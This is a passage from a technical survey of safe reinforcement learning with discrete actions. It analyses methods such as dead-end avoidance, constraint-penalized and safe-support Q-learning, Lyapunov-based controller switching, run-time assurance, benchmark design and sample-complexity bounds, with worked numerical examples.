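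The rule doesn't enforce a small risk budget. In the middle lane, the limits for keeping the lane, moving left and moving right are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.98, so an agent that chooses among them at random already satisfies all three. An action with p = 0.5 may be tried half the time, which gives a 25% chance of entering a dead-end at that step. The rule suits games with obvious traps and failures that do little harm better than driving, where almost every action has a small risk.

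The guarantee also requires an accurate Q_c, which the agent normally learns from its own failures. If the estimate is too low, the limit is too loose. One sign of this is a long run that ends in failure even though every action had a Q_c near 0. Random outcomes can also make the rule impossible to follow. If there are three available actions and each has a Q_c of 0.9, the limits on their probabilities add up to only 0.3, but the probabilities must sum to 1.

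Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that many methods become overcautious because they judge states by what the task policy would do next. If the agent wrongly judges a state unsafe, it can correct the mistake only by taking actions it believes are unsafe. They instead judge each state by the safest policy the agent could follow from there, so a state counts as a dead-end only if even that policy would fail. Their way of separating dead-ends from other states assumes deterministic outcomes.

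*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to intensive care, where a dead-end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. It uses the same rule to warn against risky treatments. The more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end, the less often doctors should choose it. Because researchers can't experiment on patients to find dead-ends, the method learns from the records of patients with sepsis, using one network to estimate the chance of death and another the chance of recovery. It doesn't try to find the best treatment, which would require data on treatments that doctors may never have given.

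The estimates identified apparent dead-ends in the records, and the rule would discourage some of the treatments patients received. This doesn't prove those treatments caused harm. Doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so if the records omit part of what the doctor saw, a treatment can look dangerous because of who received it. A dead-end in the records might also be survivable with a treatment that nobody tried.

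### Learning only from recorded data

An agent that learns from recordings causes no new violations during training, but it can't test its estimates. If the recordings contain only careful drivers who never crash, an estimate of Q_c = 0 for every action fits the data perfectly. That includes moving into the path of a fast car, which no driver in the recordings did.

Recordings that include crashes don't fully solve this, because a neural network must still estimate the values of actions that nobody took in similar states. The agent then picks the action that looks best, which tends to be the one with the most favourable error. In the earlier example, an action with a true risk of 0.08 had a 16% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 0.05. With nine such actions and independent errors, there is a 79% chance that at least one appears to meet it. An agent learning online would discover the mistake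 by trying that action, but an agent learning only from recordings can't try it and so keeps the wrong estimate.

Several methods keep the agent close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the task values of other actions, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) removes actions that a model of the data considers unlikely. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that staying close to the recorded actions doesn't make an agent safe, because those actions may be unsafe.

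Constraints-penalized Q-learning, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced in 2022, adds a separate safety value and treats unfamiliar actions as costly. It generates actions unlike those in the data and adds a term to the training loss that pushes their Q_c up. The task target then counts only next actions that pass the safety limit l:

r + γ E[ 1{Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l} Q_r(s′, a′) ]

The factor 1{…} is 1 if the action passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the recordings from the middle lane never show a car moving left, and the network estimates a task value of 8 and a crash risk of 0.01 for that move. The extra loss might raise the risk estimate to 0.5. Moving left then fails and contributes 0 to the target instead of 8, so the agent gets no credit for reaching a state where it could move left.

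Counting a forbidden action as 0 differs slightly from the constrained update, which leaves the action out of the target. The 0 discourages the action only if the permitted actions have positive values. If every step has a negative reward and the permitted actions are worth −6 and −3, a forbidden action worth 0 has the highest value. Adding a constant to the rewards can fix this in tasks of fixed length, but in other tasks it may lead the agent to prolong or shorten episodes.

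The method assumes that it can detect unfamiliar actions and that the recorded costs are complete. If it detects too few, the agent will take actions that have a low Q_c but lead to violations. If it labels too many actions as unfamiliar, the agent will reject safe ones and do little more than copy the recordings. The extra loss also means that Q_c no longer measures risk alone, and a value of 0.5 may only mean that an action is unfamiliar. Held-out recordings can show whether Q_c is accurate for recorded actions but not for unfamiliar ones.

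### A trusted controller

A controller that already acts safely can collect new data, even if it does the task badly. Safe-support Q-learning gathers all its experience with such a controller, called the behaviour policy, and the learning agent never acts during training. The behaviour policy has to vary its actions enough for the agent to find better ones than the policy usually takes.

The same problem with unseen actions arises, since the agent never observes an unsafe move. Lim and colleagues respond by making the learning target depend on how often the behaviour policy takes each action. Let b(a′) be the probability that it takes action a′ in the next state. In place of the maximum over next actions, the target uses the policy π that maximises

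Σ π(a′) Q(s′, a′) − β Σ π(a′) ln[ π(a′) / b(a′) ]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when π and b are identical and grows as π puts more probability on actions that b rarely takes. The weight β sets how much the divergence counts.

To solve for π, set the derivative for each action equal to a common constant, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives

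π(a′) = b(a′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ b(a′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β)

Taking logarithms shows that Q(s′, a′) − β ln[π(a′)/b(a′)] equals β ln Z for every action. The quantity being maximised is the average of these equal terms, so it is also β ln Z. The target is therefore

r + γ β ln Σ b(a′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β)

This target replaces the usual one in an otherwise ordinary DQN. With a uniform b, the method matches soft Q-learning, which rewards randomness, up to a constant. For γ below 1, the update is a contraction, so the values have a single solution.

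The formula for the divergence needs every b(a′) to be positive, so Lim and colleagues mix a small amount of uniform randomness into b when computing the target. Suppose the controller in the middle lane keeps its lane 70% of the time, moves right 30% of the time and never moves left. Mixing in 3% uniform randomness gives probabilities of 0.689, 0.301 and 0.01. If the network guesses 8 for the untried move to the left, the results for a car entering the middle lane with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9 are:

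| β | Target | Chance that the learned policy moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.20 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 7.17 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 6.17 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 5.96 | 3.5% |
| Very large | 5.61 | 1.0% |

With a small β, the target is close to the ordinary one and the car usually moves left, but with a very large β the agent copies the controller. Lim and colleagues' claim that the added randomness doesn't affect safety holds during training, because the original behaviour policy collects all the data. But their formula for the final policy also contains the mixed version of b, so the final policy can take actions that the controller never took. Removing those actions after training would fix this.

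Safe-support Q-learning was tested with five random seeds on two standard problems. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. One behaviour policy was hand-written and never moved towards a hole, and another was learned from safe recordings. Both safe-support and ordinary Q-learning outperformed the behaviour policy, but the safe-support version learned faster and varied less between seeds. Ordinary Q-learning also overestimated the values of states near the holes.

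FrozenLake is an easy test of the problem with unseen actions. Each untried move into a hole kept its starting value of 0 in the table, which is also its true value because falling in earns no reward. If every step had given the agent a small negative reward, the same 0 would have made the holes look attractive.

The CartPole experiments are harder because a neural network has to estimate the missing values. Lim and colleagues counted a pole angle above 9 degrees as unsafe, and an episode ended at 12 degrees or after 500 steps. A network imitated a standard feedback controller, with some randomness added. With two actions, safe-support Q-learning consistently reached the maximum score, whether the behaviour policy came from the controller or from recordings of it. Most of the alternatives, which included DQN, CQL and BCQ, failed or were unstable.

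The method became overcautious when the agent chose a continuous force and the behaviour policy was estimated from recordings. Its scores stayed low, its Q-values no longer matched the returns it received, and some of the alternatives did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues attribute the overcaution to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy. The discrete versions didn't have this problem, so it may matter less for a DQN, but they were tested with only two actions, which is limited evidence.

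To compare safety, they grouped saved policies by score. Among policies that kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, those from the new method had the smallest maximum angles. In most score ranges, the new method's policies also had fewer episodes that exceeded 9 degrees. This comparison covers the learned policies, but the central claim is about safety during training, which depends entirely on the behaviour policy. The paper assumes that this policy stays within the safe states, but allows that in practice it may occasionally leave them.

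A violation while the controller collects data shows immediately that this assumption is false. Too little variety in the controller's actions is harder to notice. Its signs are a learned policy that hardly improves on the controller and, as in the continuous experiments, predicted values that don't match the returns.

### A model of the system

With an accurate model, a designer can build a list of actions that are all safe and let the agent explore among them. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, published in April 2026, does this for a simulated quadcopter, where each action selects the settings of a feedback controller. In 40 test flights per policy, even a policy that picked controllers at random had no unsafe flights. Learning affected only performance. The trained DQN scored about −1,870 and averaged 27 controller switches per flight, compared with about −2,350 and 987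 switches for the random policy.

The proof in that paper covers each controller separately, which isn't enough if the agent can switch between them. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y. At each step, controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0.1x), and controller B changes it to (0.1y, 2x). Using either one twice shrinks both errors to a fifth of their size. But using A and then B turns (x, y) into (0.01x, 4y), so alternating between two stable controllers makes y four times as large every two steps. An exploring agent could easily produce that sequence.

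A later paper from largely the same group fixes this. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, require all the controllers to share one Lyapunov function, V. This is a single number that measures how far the quadcopter is from its planned path, taking into account errors in position, speed and other quantities. Whichever controller is active,

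dV/dt ≤ −k₁‖z‖² + k₂w²

where z is the list of errors, w measures how sharply the planned path changes, and k₁ and k₂ are the same positive constants for every controller. The first term pulls V down and the second may push it up. The designer picks a limit ρ high enough that the first term outweighs the second wherever V = ρ, but low enough that every error stays within its permitted range. V then can't rise past ρ, and switching controllers doesn't change V because the errors don't jump. A quadcopter that starts with V below ρ stays there under any sequence of choices, including random ones.

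The DQN chose among 81 such controllers every 0.1 seconds, and its reward contained no safety penalty. To test the guarantee, Tsai and colleagues started 700 simulated flights at between 5% and 90% of the limit, using a fixed controller, five trained DQNs and random switching. V did not exceed ρ in any flight. On the main task, the average hovering error was 10.9 millimetres with the DQN and 13.3 millimetres with the fixed controller. The improvement is modest, partly because a shared V excludes many controllers that would be stable on their own.

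The guarantee assumes an exact model, up-to-date sensor readings, motors that never reach their limits, and orientations for which the controller's equations can be solved. It covers only the distance from the planned path, so a quadcopter could hit an obstacle on that path while V stayed low.

Tsai and colleagues broke some of these assumptions on purpose. They also trained a DQN on a list of controllers that were individually stable but for which their calculation found no shared V. The table gives the percentage of flights that stayed within physical limits on height, position and tilt:

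| Condition | Fixed controller | DQN, shared V | DQN, no shared V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Wind, noise, model errors and delay | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The difference may be due to the more aggressive controllers in the list without a shared V, rather than to the lack of a shared V itself, since aggressive feedback usually copes badly with delay. Comparing two lists with a similar range of settings would separate the two explanations. Without any disturbance, the DQN with no shared V was just as safe as the others, so normal test flights wouldn't have revealed the missing guarantee.

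With a delay of 100 ms, no policy stayed safe. Motors reached their limits and V rose far above ρ. An operator can monitor both in flight. A rise above ρ proves that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false, because V can't exceed ρ when they all hold. The agent's task performance can also suffer before safety does. In a 2 m/s wind, the DQN reached its destination on time in 82% of flights, compared with 100% for the fixed controller.

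## Comparing variants on sample efficiency and safety

Two engineers train agents to change lanes in the same simulator. Agent A learns with a crash penalty, and agent B with a cautious learned mask. Episodes last about 100 steps, and the engineers test both agents without exploration after every 100,000 steps. These are invented results:

| Training steps | A: return | A: crash rate in tests | A: training crashes so far | B: return | B: crash rate in tests | B: training crashes so far |
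|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 8.0% | 120 | 35 | 2.0% | 25 |
| 200,000 | 80 | 5.0% | 180 | 55 | 1.5% | 42 |
| 300,000 | 88 | 2.5% | 215 | 70 | 1.0% | 54 |
| 400,000 | 90 | 1.5% | 235 | 80 | 0.8% | 63 |
| 500,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 248 | 84 | 0.7% | 71 |

If the target is a return of 80, A is twice as sample-efficient as B, because A needs 200,000 steps and B needs 400,000. If the target also requires a crash rate of at most 1%, A needs 500,000 steps and B still needs 400,000.

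The engineers can also compare the agents at equal return. When each first reaches a return of 80, A crashes in 5% of test episodes and B in 0.8%. This controls for the common problem of an agent looking safe because it does very little, but it compares a half-trained A with a nearly finished B. To compare finished agents, the engineers would train each method with several penalties or risk limits, plot final return against final crash rate, and compare crash rates at the same return.

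Which agent is better depends on whether training crashes do any harm. In a simulator, A's 177 extra crashes waste only computing time, and A ends with a higher return. Suppose a crash on a real road is as bad as losing 1,000 units of return. After training, A's return is 6 units per trip higher than B's, but its crash rate is 0.2 percentage points higher, so its net advantage is 4 units per trip. A would need about 44,000 trips to make up for its extra training crashes.

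### A protocol for a fair comparison

A single score would hide these differences. A useful report gives four results separately:

- the return of the final policy;
- the cost or violation rate of the final policy, without exploration;
- the total number of violations during training, including those from random exploration;
- the number of steps to a target that includes both return and safety, along with the number of runs that never reach it.

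If a filter or backup controller is active, the report should also include how often it intervenes and, if this can be tested safely, how the policy behaves without it.

All methods need the same interaction budget, and that budget should cover everything an agent learns from. If a safety critic is pretrained for 500,000 steps on an easier task, those steps count, even if they caused no harm. Recorded data and trial runs used to set a threshold also count. If pretraining steps are much easier to obtain than steps on the real task, the report can list the two separately.

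Each method should also get the same number of tuning trials, with the same rule for picking the best settings. If the experimenter tries 50 settings for a new method and one for the baseline, the new method is more likely to score well by chance. The final test should use scenarios that played no part in choosing the settings. The experimenter should also fix the rule for picking a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training, before training starts. Otherwise, the experimenter may report the best moment of an unstable run.

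Giving every method the same prior knowledge is harder. In the lane-changing study by Kalweit and colleagues, the constrained DQN's mask contained rules that the penalty baselines had to learn, and the filters Krasowski's group tested used a model that the unfiltered agents lacked. Such experiments show that the information is useful, but not that the method uses it better than another method would. A fairer baseline would get the same information in a different form. For example, a penalised DQN could receive the mask's yes-or-no entries as inputs.

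Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds, since the same code can produce a good policy on one run and a bad one on the next. Ten runs is a reasonable minimum for a simulation that takes little compute. The report should give an interval across runs for each result, as well as the results of the individual runs.

### What a clean test record shows

Safe agents fail rarely, so ordinary test sizes say little about how safe they are. Suppose an agent completes 300 test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

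p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When no episodes fail, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of episodes.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top rows matter for training runs. If all ten runs of a method produce a safe policy, the method could still produce an unsafe one in about a quarter of runs. More test episodes don't lower this figure, because they measure only the networks already trained. Running 300 episodes on one trained network still counts as only one trial of the method.

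Comparing two agents takes even more data. Suppose one agent crashes 3 times in 300 episodes and the other crashes 9 times in 300. If both had the same true crash rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven.

### Lexicographic DQN against constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues tested their lexicographic DQN and two other methods, LA2C and LPPO, which apply the same ranking to algorithms that learn a policy directly. They used three environments, with ten training runs per method, and plotted reward and cost against the number of interactions.

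The comparison included three methods with explicit limits. RCPO uses a multiplier to keep the expected cost within a budget. AproPO looks for a policy whose average reward and average cost both fall within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set level. The limits were:

| Method | CartSafe | GridNav | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | Expected cost at most 10 | At most 5 | At most 1 |
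| AproPO | Reward 90 to 350, cost 0 to 10 | Reward 90 to 100, cost 0 to 5 | Reward 9 to 10, cost 0 to 1 |
| VaR_AC | Cost under 10 with probability 95% | Under 5 with probability 95% | Under 1 with probability 95% |
| Lexicographic methods | Lowest cost, then highest reward | Same | Same |

CartSafe is a version of Cart-Pole in which the agent receives more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. Every method except VaR_AC learned a fairly safe policy. Among the safer methods, the lexicographic DQN obtained the most reward, roughly matching an ordinary DQN. LA2C and LPPO had lower costs but also less reward.

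If the cost only needs to stay under 10, the lexicographic DQN did best. But the lexicographic methods were supposed to minimise cost first, and LA2C and LPPO did that better.

GridNav is a large grid with a goal and a number of unsafe squares, and a random move replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time. The lexicographic DQN was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. AproPO did badly on both measures.

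The lexicographic DQN could have earned nothing because that was the correct solution to its problem. With random moves, any path near an unsafe square carries some risk. If the agent can wait somewhere with no unsafe squares nearby, waiting is the better choice under a strict ordering, however large the reward at the goal. The tolerance was 5% of the best safety value, so it would have allowed almost no extra risk here. The DQN might equally have failed to learn the task. Solving the grid exactly for the lexicographic objective would show which explanation is right.

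In Intersection, a car has to cross a junction in dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. All the methods had about as many collisions as a random agent, but they learned to earn more reward. LA2C and RCPO earned the most among the constrained methods. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the lexicographic agents still improved on their second objective when the first proved too hard. A designer who ranked safety first might prefer training to stop at that point, because the trained car reaches its destination more often but still collides about as often as a random agent.

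RCPO's budget in Intersection was also loose enough that a car with exactly one collision in every episode would meet it. RCPO's high collision rate therefore does not necessarily mean the method failed, whereas VaR_AC had to avoid collisions in 95% of episodes and clearly did not.

The methods in these experiments solve different problems. Tightening RCPO's budget or increasing the lexicographic DQN's tolerance would change that method's balance between reward and cost. Plotting reward and cost for several settings of each method would show whether one was safer at the same reward. Skalse's group varied the DQN's tolerance from 0 to 1 in CartSafe and found that performance changed fairly gradually.

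They also measured how learning time grows with the number of ranked objectives. On randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, they counted the episodes until an agent's average reward settled. The episode count grew more slowly than the number of objectives. But it doesn't measure how good the agent's policy is, so an agent that settled early on a poor policy would look efficient.

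### A multiplier against run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a safety layer that replaces dangerous actions with the output of a backup controller. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) compared a DQN under such a layer with one that uses a multiplier. The agents had to stabilise a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions.

Each action combined a control command with the length of time to hold it, which gave 168 to 792 actions. The agents received more reward for holding commands longer, because this saves communication. Before each action, a simplified linear model predicted the next tilt angle. If the prediction exceeded a limit of 8.6 to 12 degrees, depending on the system, the safety layer switched to a standard feedback controller and the shortest hold time. The multiplier agent used the same prediction, but exceeding the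 limit only reduced its reward.

The results are averages over three training runs, each tested for 100 episodes. The "best" columns use the checkpoint with the highest average reward per step.

| System and method | Update interval, best (s) | Steps with a warning, best | Steps past the limit, best | Steps with a warning, final | Steps past the limit, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, multiplier | 0.304 | 6.2% | 8.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
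| Pendulum, override | 0.385 | 0.4% | 0 by design | 0.5% | 0 by design |
| Cart and pole, multiplier | 0.149 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Cart and pole, override | 0.308 | 0.04% | 0 by design | 11.6% | 0 by design |
| Quadrotor, multiplier | 0.188 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 65.7% | 59.4% |
| Quadrotor, override | 0.281 | 2.0% | 0 by design | 12.2% | 0 by design |

The original table's headings are easy to misread. It labels the warning columns "Pred. Safety (%)", although a higher number means more danger. Haroon and colleagues also count a warning as an override for one method and as a constraint violation for the other. The warning rates can be used to compare how often each policy chose an action that looked dangerous, but not how much harm each caused, because the safety layer replaced the action in one case and let it go ahead in the other.

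Haroon and colleagues did not measure the zeros for the override method. They state that violations are impossible by construction, but they prove only that the backup controller never increases a Lyapunov function in the linear model. They acknowledge that the tilt angle can still grow briefly while the function's value falls. The multiplier agent's results for the pendulum also give reason for doubt. That agent was past the limit on more steps than had warnings, so the prediction must have missed some violations. The linear model may be more accurate in the states that the override agent visits, but counting how often that agent passed the limit would have settled the question.

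The evidence is better for the cart and pole, because an episode ends when the pole passes 12 degrees, which is also the safety limit. In the main comparison with other controllers, all of the override agent's episodes ran for the full 50 seconds, so its pole never passed the limit. The pendulum and the quadrotor can go well past their limits before an episode ends, so completed episodes are much weaker evidence of safety.

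The same rule makes the multiplier agent look safer than it was, because an episode that ends when the agent passes the limit can contribute at most one violation. The final agents' violation rate of 0.3% of steps could mean that every episode ended in a failure after about 385 steps, and Haroon and colleagues report that many did end early. The share of episodes with a failure would have been a better measure.

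Three runs are also too few to estimate the multiplier's average precisely. The final pendulum agents spent a mean of 43.5% of steps past the limit, with a standard deviation between runs of 48.6 percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the mean is 43.5 plus or minus 121, wider than the range from 0 to 100%. Some runs must have gone very badly and others quite well, but three runs aren't enough to estimate how often each happens.

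The override agent wasn't stable either. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, its average update interval on the cart and pole fell from 0.308 to 0.150 seconds and its override rate rose from 0.04% to 11.6%.

The experiment supports using an override when a good backup controller is available. It is weaker evidence against multipliers, because only the override agent had access to a controller that stabilises the system by itself. Adding the same safety layer to the trained multiplier agent would separate the effect of the training method from that of the layer. When Haroon's group removed both the override and its penalty, the quadrotor agent averaged 0.222 seconds between updates, longer than the multiplier agent's 0.188. The multiplier may therefore have been badly tuned for that system.

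The learning algorithm also seems to matter. In a three-dimensional quadrotor test that used SAC instead of DQN, the multiplier agent had no violations and an average interval of about 0.31 seconds, comparable to the override agent's 0.302. That test used a single training run.

### Test environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, is a set of eight small grids in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Each grid isolates one problem. In one, the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, and it receives its distance from the nearest water as extra information, much like the margin g(s). In another, the agent trains with lava in one place and is tested with the lava moved.

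Each grid has a reward that the agent receives and a performance score that it never observes. In the water and lava grids the two are the same, and the difficulty is to explore safely or cope with change. In other grids they differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while scoring badly. This tests whether the reward left out something the designer cared about. An agent with a separate cost can do well in these grids only if the designer included the omitted harm in the cost.

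Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released in 2019, was designed for constrained problems. Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards, and the environment reports reward and cost separately. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't memorise one safe path. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper, compares agents on return, final cost and average cost per step over all of training. It ranks any agent that meets the cost limit above any that doesn't. Between two agents that meet it, one is better only if it improves on return or training cost without doing worse on the other. If A and B both met the limit, neither would rank above the other.

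The robots in Safety Gym have continuous controls, so an experimenter can use a DQN only by replacing the controls with a list of discrete actions. The choice of list affects the result, because too few actions may rule out the best manoeuvre and too many make learning slow. Haroon and colleagues switched to SAC for the three-dimensional quadrotor because a grid over its controls had 5,000 combinations.

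Work from 2026 on discrete actions still relies heavily on small problems, such as lava grids, FrozenLake and cart-pole. Even results on the same problem may not be comparable, because a policy could be safe by one definition and unsafe by another. For cart-pole, Safe-support Q-learning treats a pole angle above 9 degrees as unsafe, while Haroon's group uses 12 degrees. In CartSafe, the cost depends on the cart's position.

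A better test for discrete actions would combine features of both older designs. It would have a small, fixed set of actions, separate reward and cost signals, layouts that change between episodes, and an exact solution for at least one small version. The exact solution would show whether an agent that earns no reward has failed or has found the best policy for its objective.

### Why exact limits take more data

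Theory can say how many samples a comparison should allow, at least for problems small enough for a table. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. They compared two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy must earn within ε of the best reward and may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it must earn within ε of the best reward without exceeding the budget at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

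relaxed: S A / [ (1 − γ)³ ε² ]

strict: S A / [ (1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε² ]

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The slack ζ is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.

Relaxed feasibility takes the same number of samples as a problem with no constraint. Strict feasibility takes more by a factor of 1/[(1 − γ)ζ]², where ζ is the slack. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a share of the highest possible cost. When that share is 5%, strict feasibility takes about 400 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility.

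In the three-route example, the robot needs the extra samples to estimate its crash probability accurately. The best mixture of routes earns a reward of 7 by using the whole crash budget of 0.05. A robot that must not exceed the budget has to aim below it by as much as its estimate could be wrong, and each 0.01 of margin reduces its reward by 0.6. Staying within 0.3 of the best reward therefore limits the margin to 0.005. Estimating a crash probability of 0.05 that accurately, at 95% confidence, takes about 7,300 trips. If the designer could accept a true crash probability of up to 0.07, the estimate could be off by 0.02 and about 460 trips would be enough.

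The multiplier λ is the rate at which this margin reduces reward. It can't exceed the reward lost by switching from the best policy to the safest one, divided by the slack, which is the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. For the robot, this limit is (7 − 4) / 0.05 = 60, which equals λ. When the slack is small, λ can be very large, so a tiny error in the estimated cost can cause a large loss of reward.

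Vaswani and colleagues reach both figures with one algorithm. It samples every action in every state equally often and builds a model from the results. It then solves the model with a Lagrange multiplier and returns a random mixture of the policies found along the way. The algorithm plans with a slightly tighter budget than the real one for strict feasibility, and a slightly looser one for relaxed feasibility. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems with a strict limit, so the task itself requires the extra samples.

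Later papers extend the result. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the simulator.

Its agent learns from ordinary episodes of H steps and needs about S A H³/ε² samples for a relaxed limit and S A H⁵/(ε²ζ²) for a strict one. The relaxed figure again matches the one for learning without a constraint. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers agents that run indefinitely, where the number of samples under a strict limit also scales with 1/(ε²ζ²).

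These bounds describe the policy at the end of learning. The online agent's final policy is a mixture of the policies it used during training, so the mixture can meet the budget on average even if some of those policies exceeded it. The bounds also don't apply directly to a DQN, because it has no table of states and, if it acts greedily, can't represent a mixture.

### Triple-Q

The algorithm closest to the methods in earlier sections is Triple-Q, which Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, designed to learn from ordinary episodes without a model or simulator. It keeps one Q-value for reward and another, C, for a "utility" that must stay above a required level. For the robot, the utility could be 1 for a trip without a crash and 0 otherwise, with a required average of 0.95. The third quantity is a virtual queue,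 Z, which records how far the agent has fallen short so far. The agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + (Z/η) C(s, a)

so Z/η acts as the multiplier. Over K episodes, the algorithm updates Z once every K^0.6 episodes and sets η to K^0.2. With 100,000 episodes, it updates Z every 1,000 episodes and η is 10. Each update adds the required utility plus a small safety margin, subtracts the average estimated utility, and resets Z to zero if the result is negative. Both Q-values learn from the next action that the agent actually takes. Rarely tried actions get a bonus in both values, so the agent explores without choosing actions at random.

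*Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had already combined Q-learning with multipliers. Its bounds allow total violations to grow, though more slowly than the number of steps. Wei and colleagues prove that Triple-Q has zero total violation when K is large enough.

"Zero violation" in the theorem means that the required utility minus the expected utility, summed over all episodes, is zero, so safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. A robot that took the fast route on its first 1,000 trips and the slow route on the next 1,000 would crash about 100 times and still have zero total violation with a budget of 0.05. An experimenter who wants to know how often an agent exceeded its budget should add up only the excesses.

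The guarantee also needs an enormous number of episodes. For the robot, which has one state, three actions, one step per trip and a slack of 0.05, the theorem requires more than 10⁴⁰ trips. Wei and colleagues report that Triple-Q quickly learned safe, high-reward policies in a grid world, as did a neural-network version in a continuous task, but the theorem doesn't cover runs that short.

Triple-Q learns without a model, but its bound on lost reward is weaker than those of the model-based methods that Wei and colleagues list. Its total loss grows at most as K^0.8, so the average loss per episode shrinks as K^−0.2, and halving it can take 32 times as many episodes. For the model-based methods, the average loss shrinks as K^−0.5, and halving it takes four times as many. However, their bounds allow total violations to grow with the square root of K. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a better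 model-free algorithm could close the gap in lost reward.
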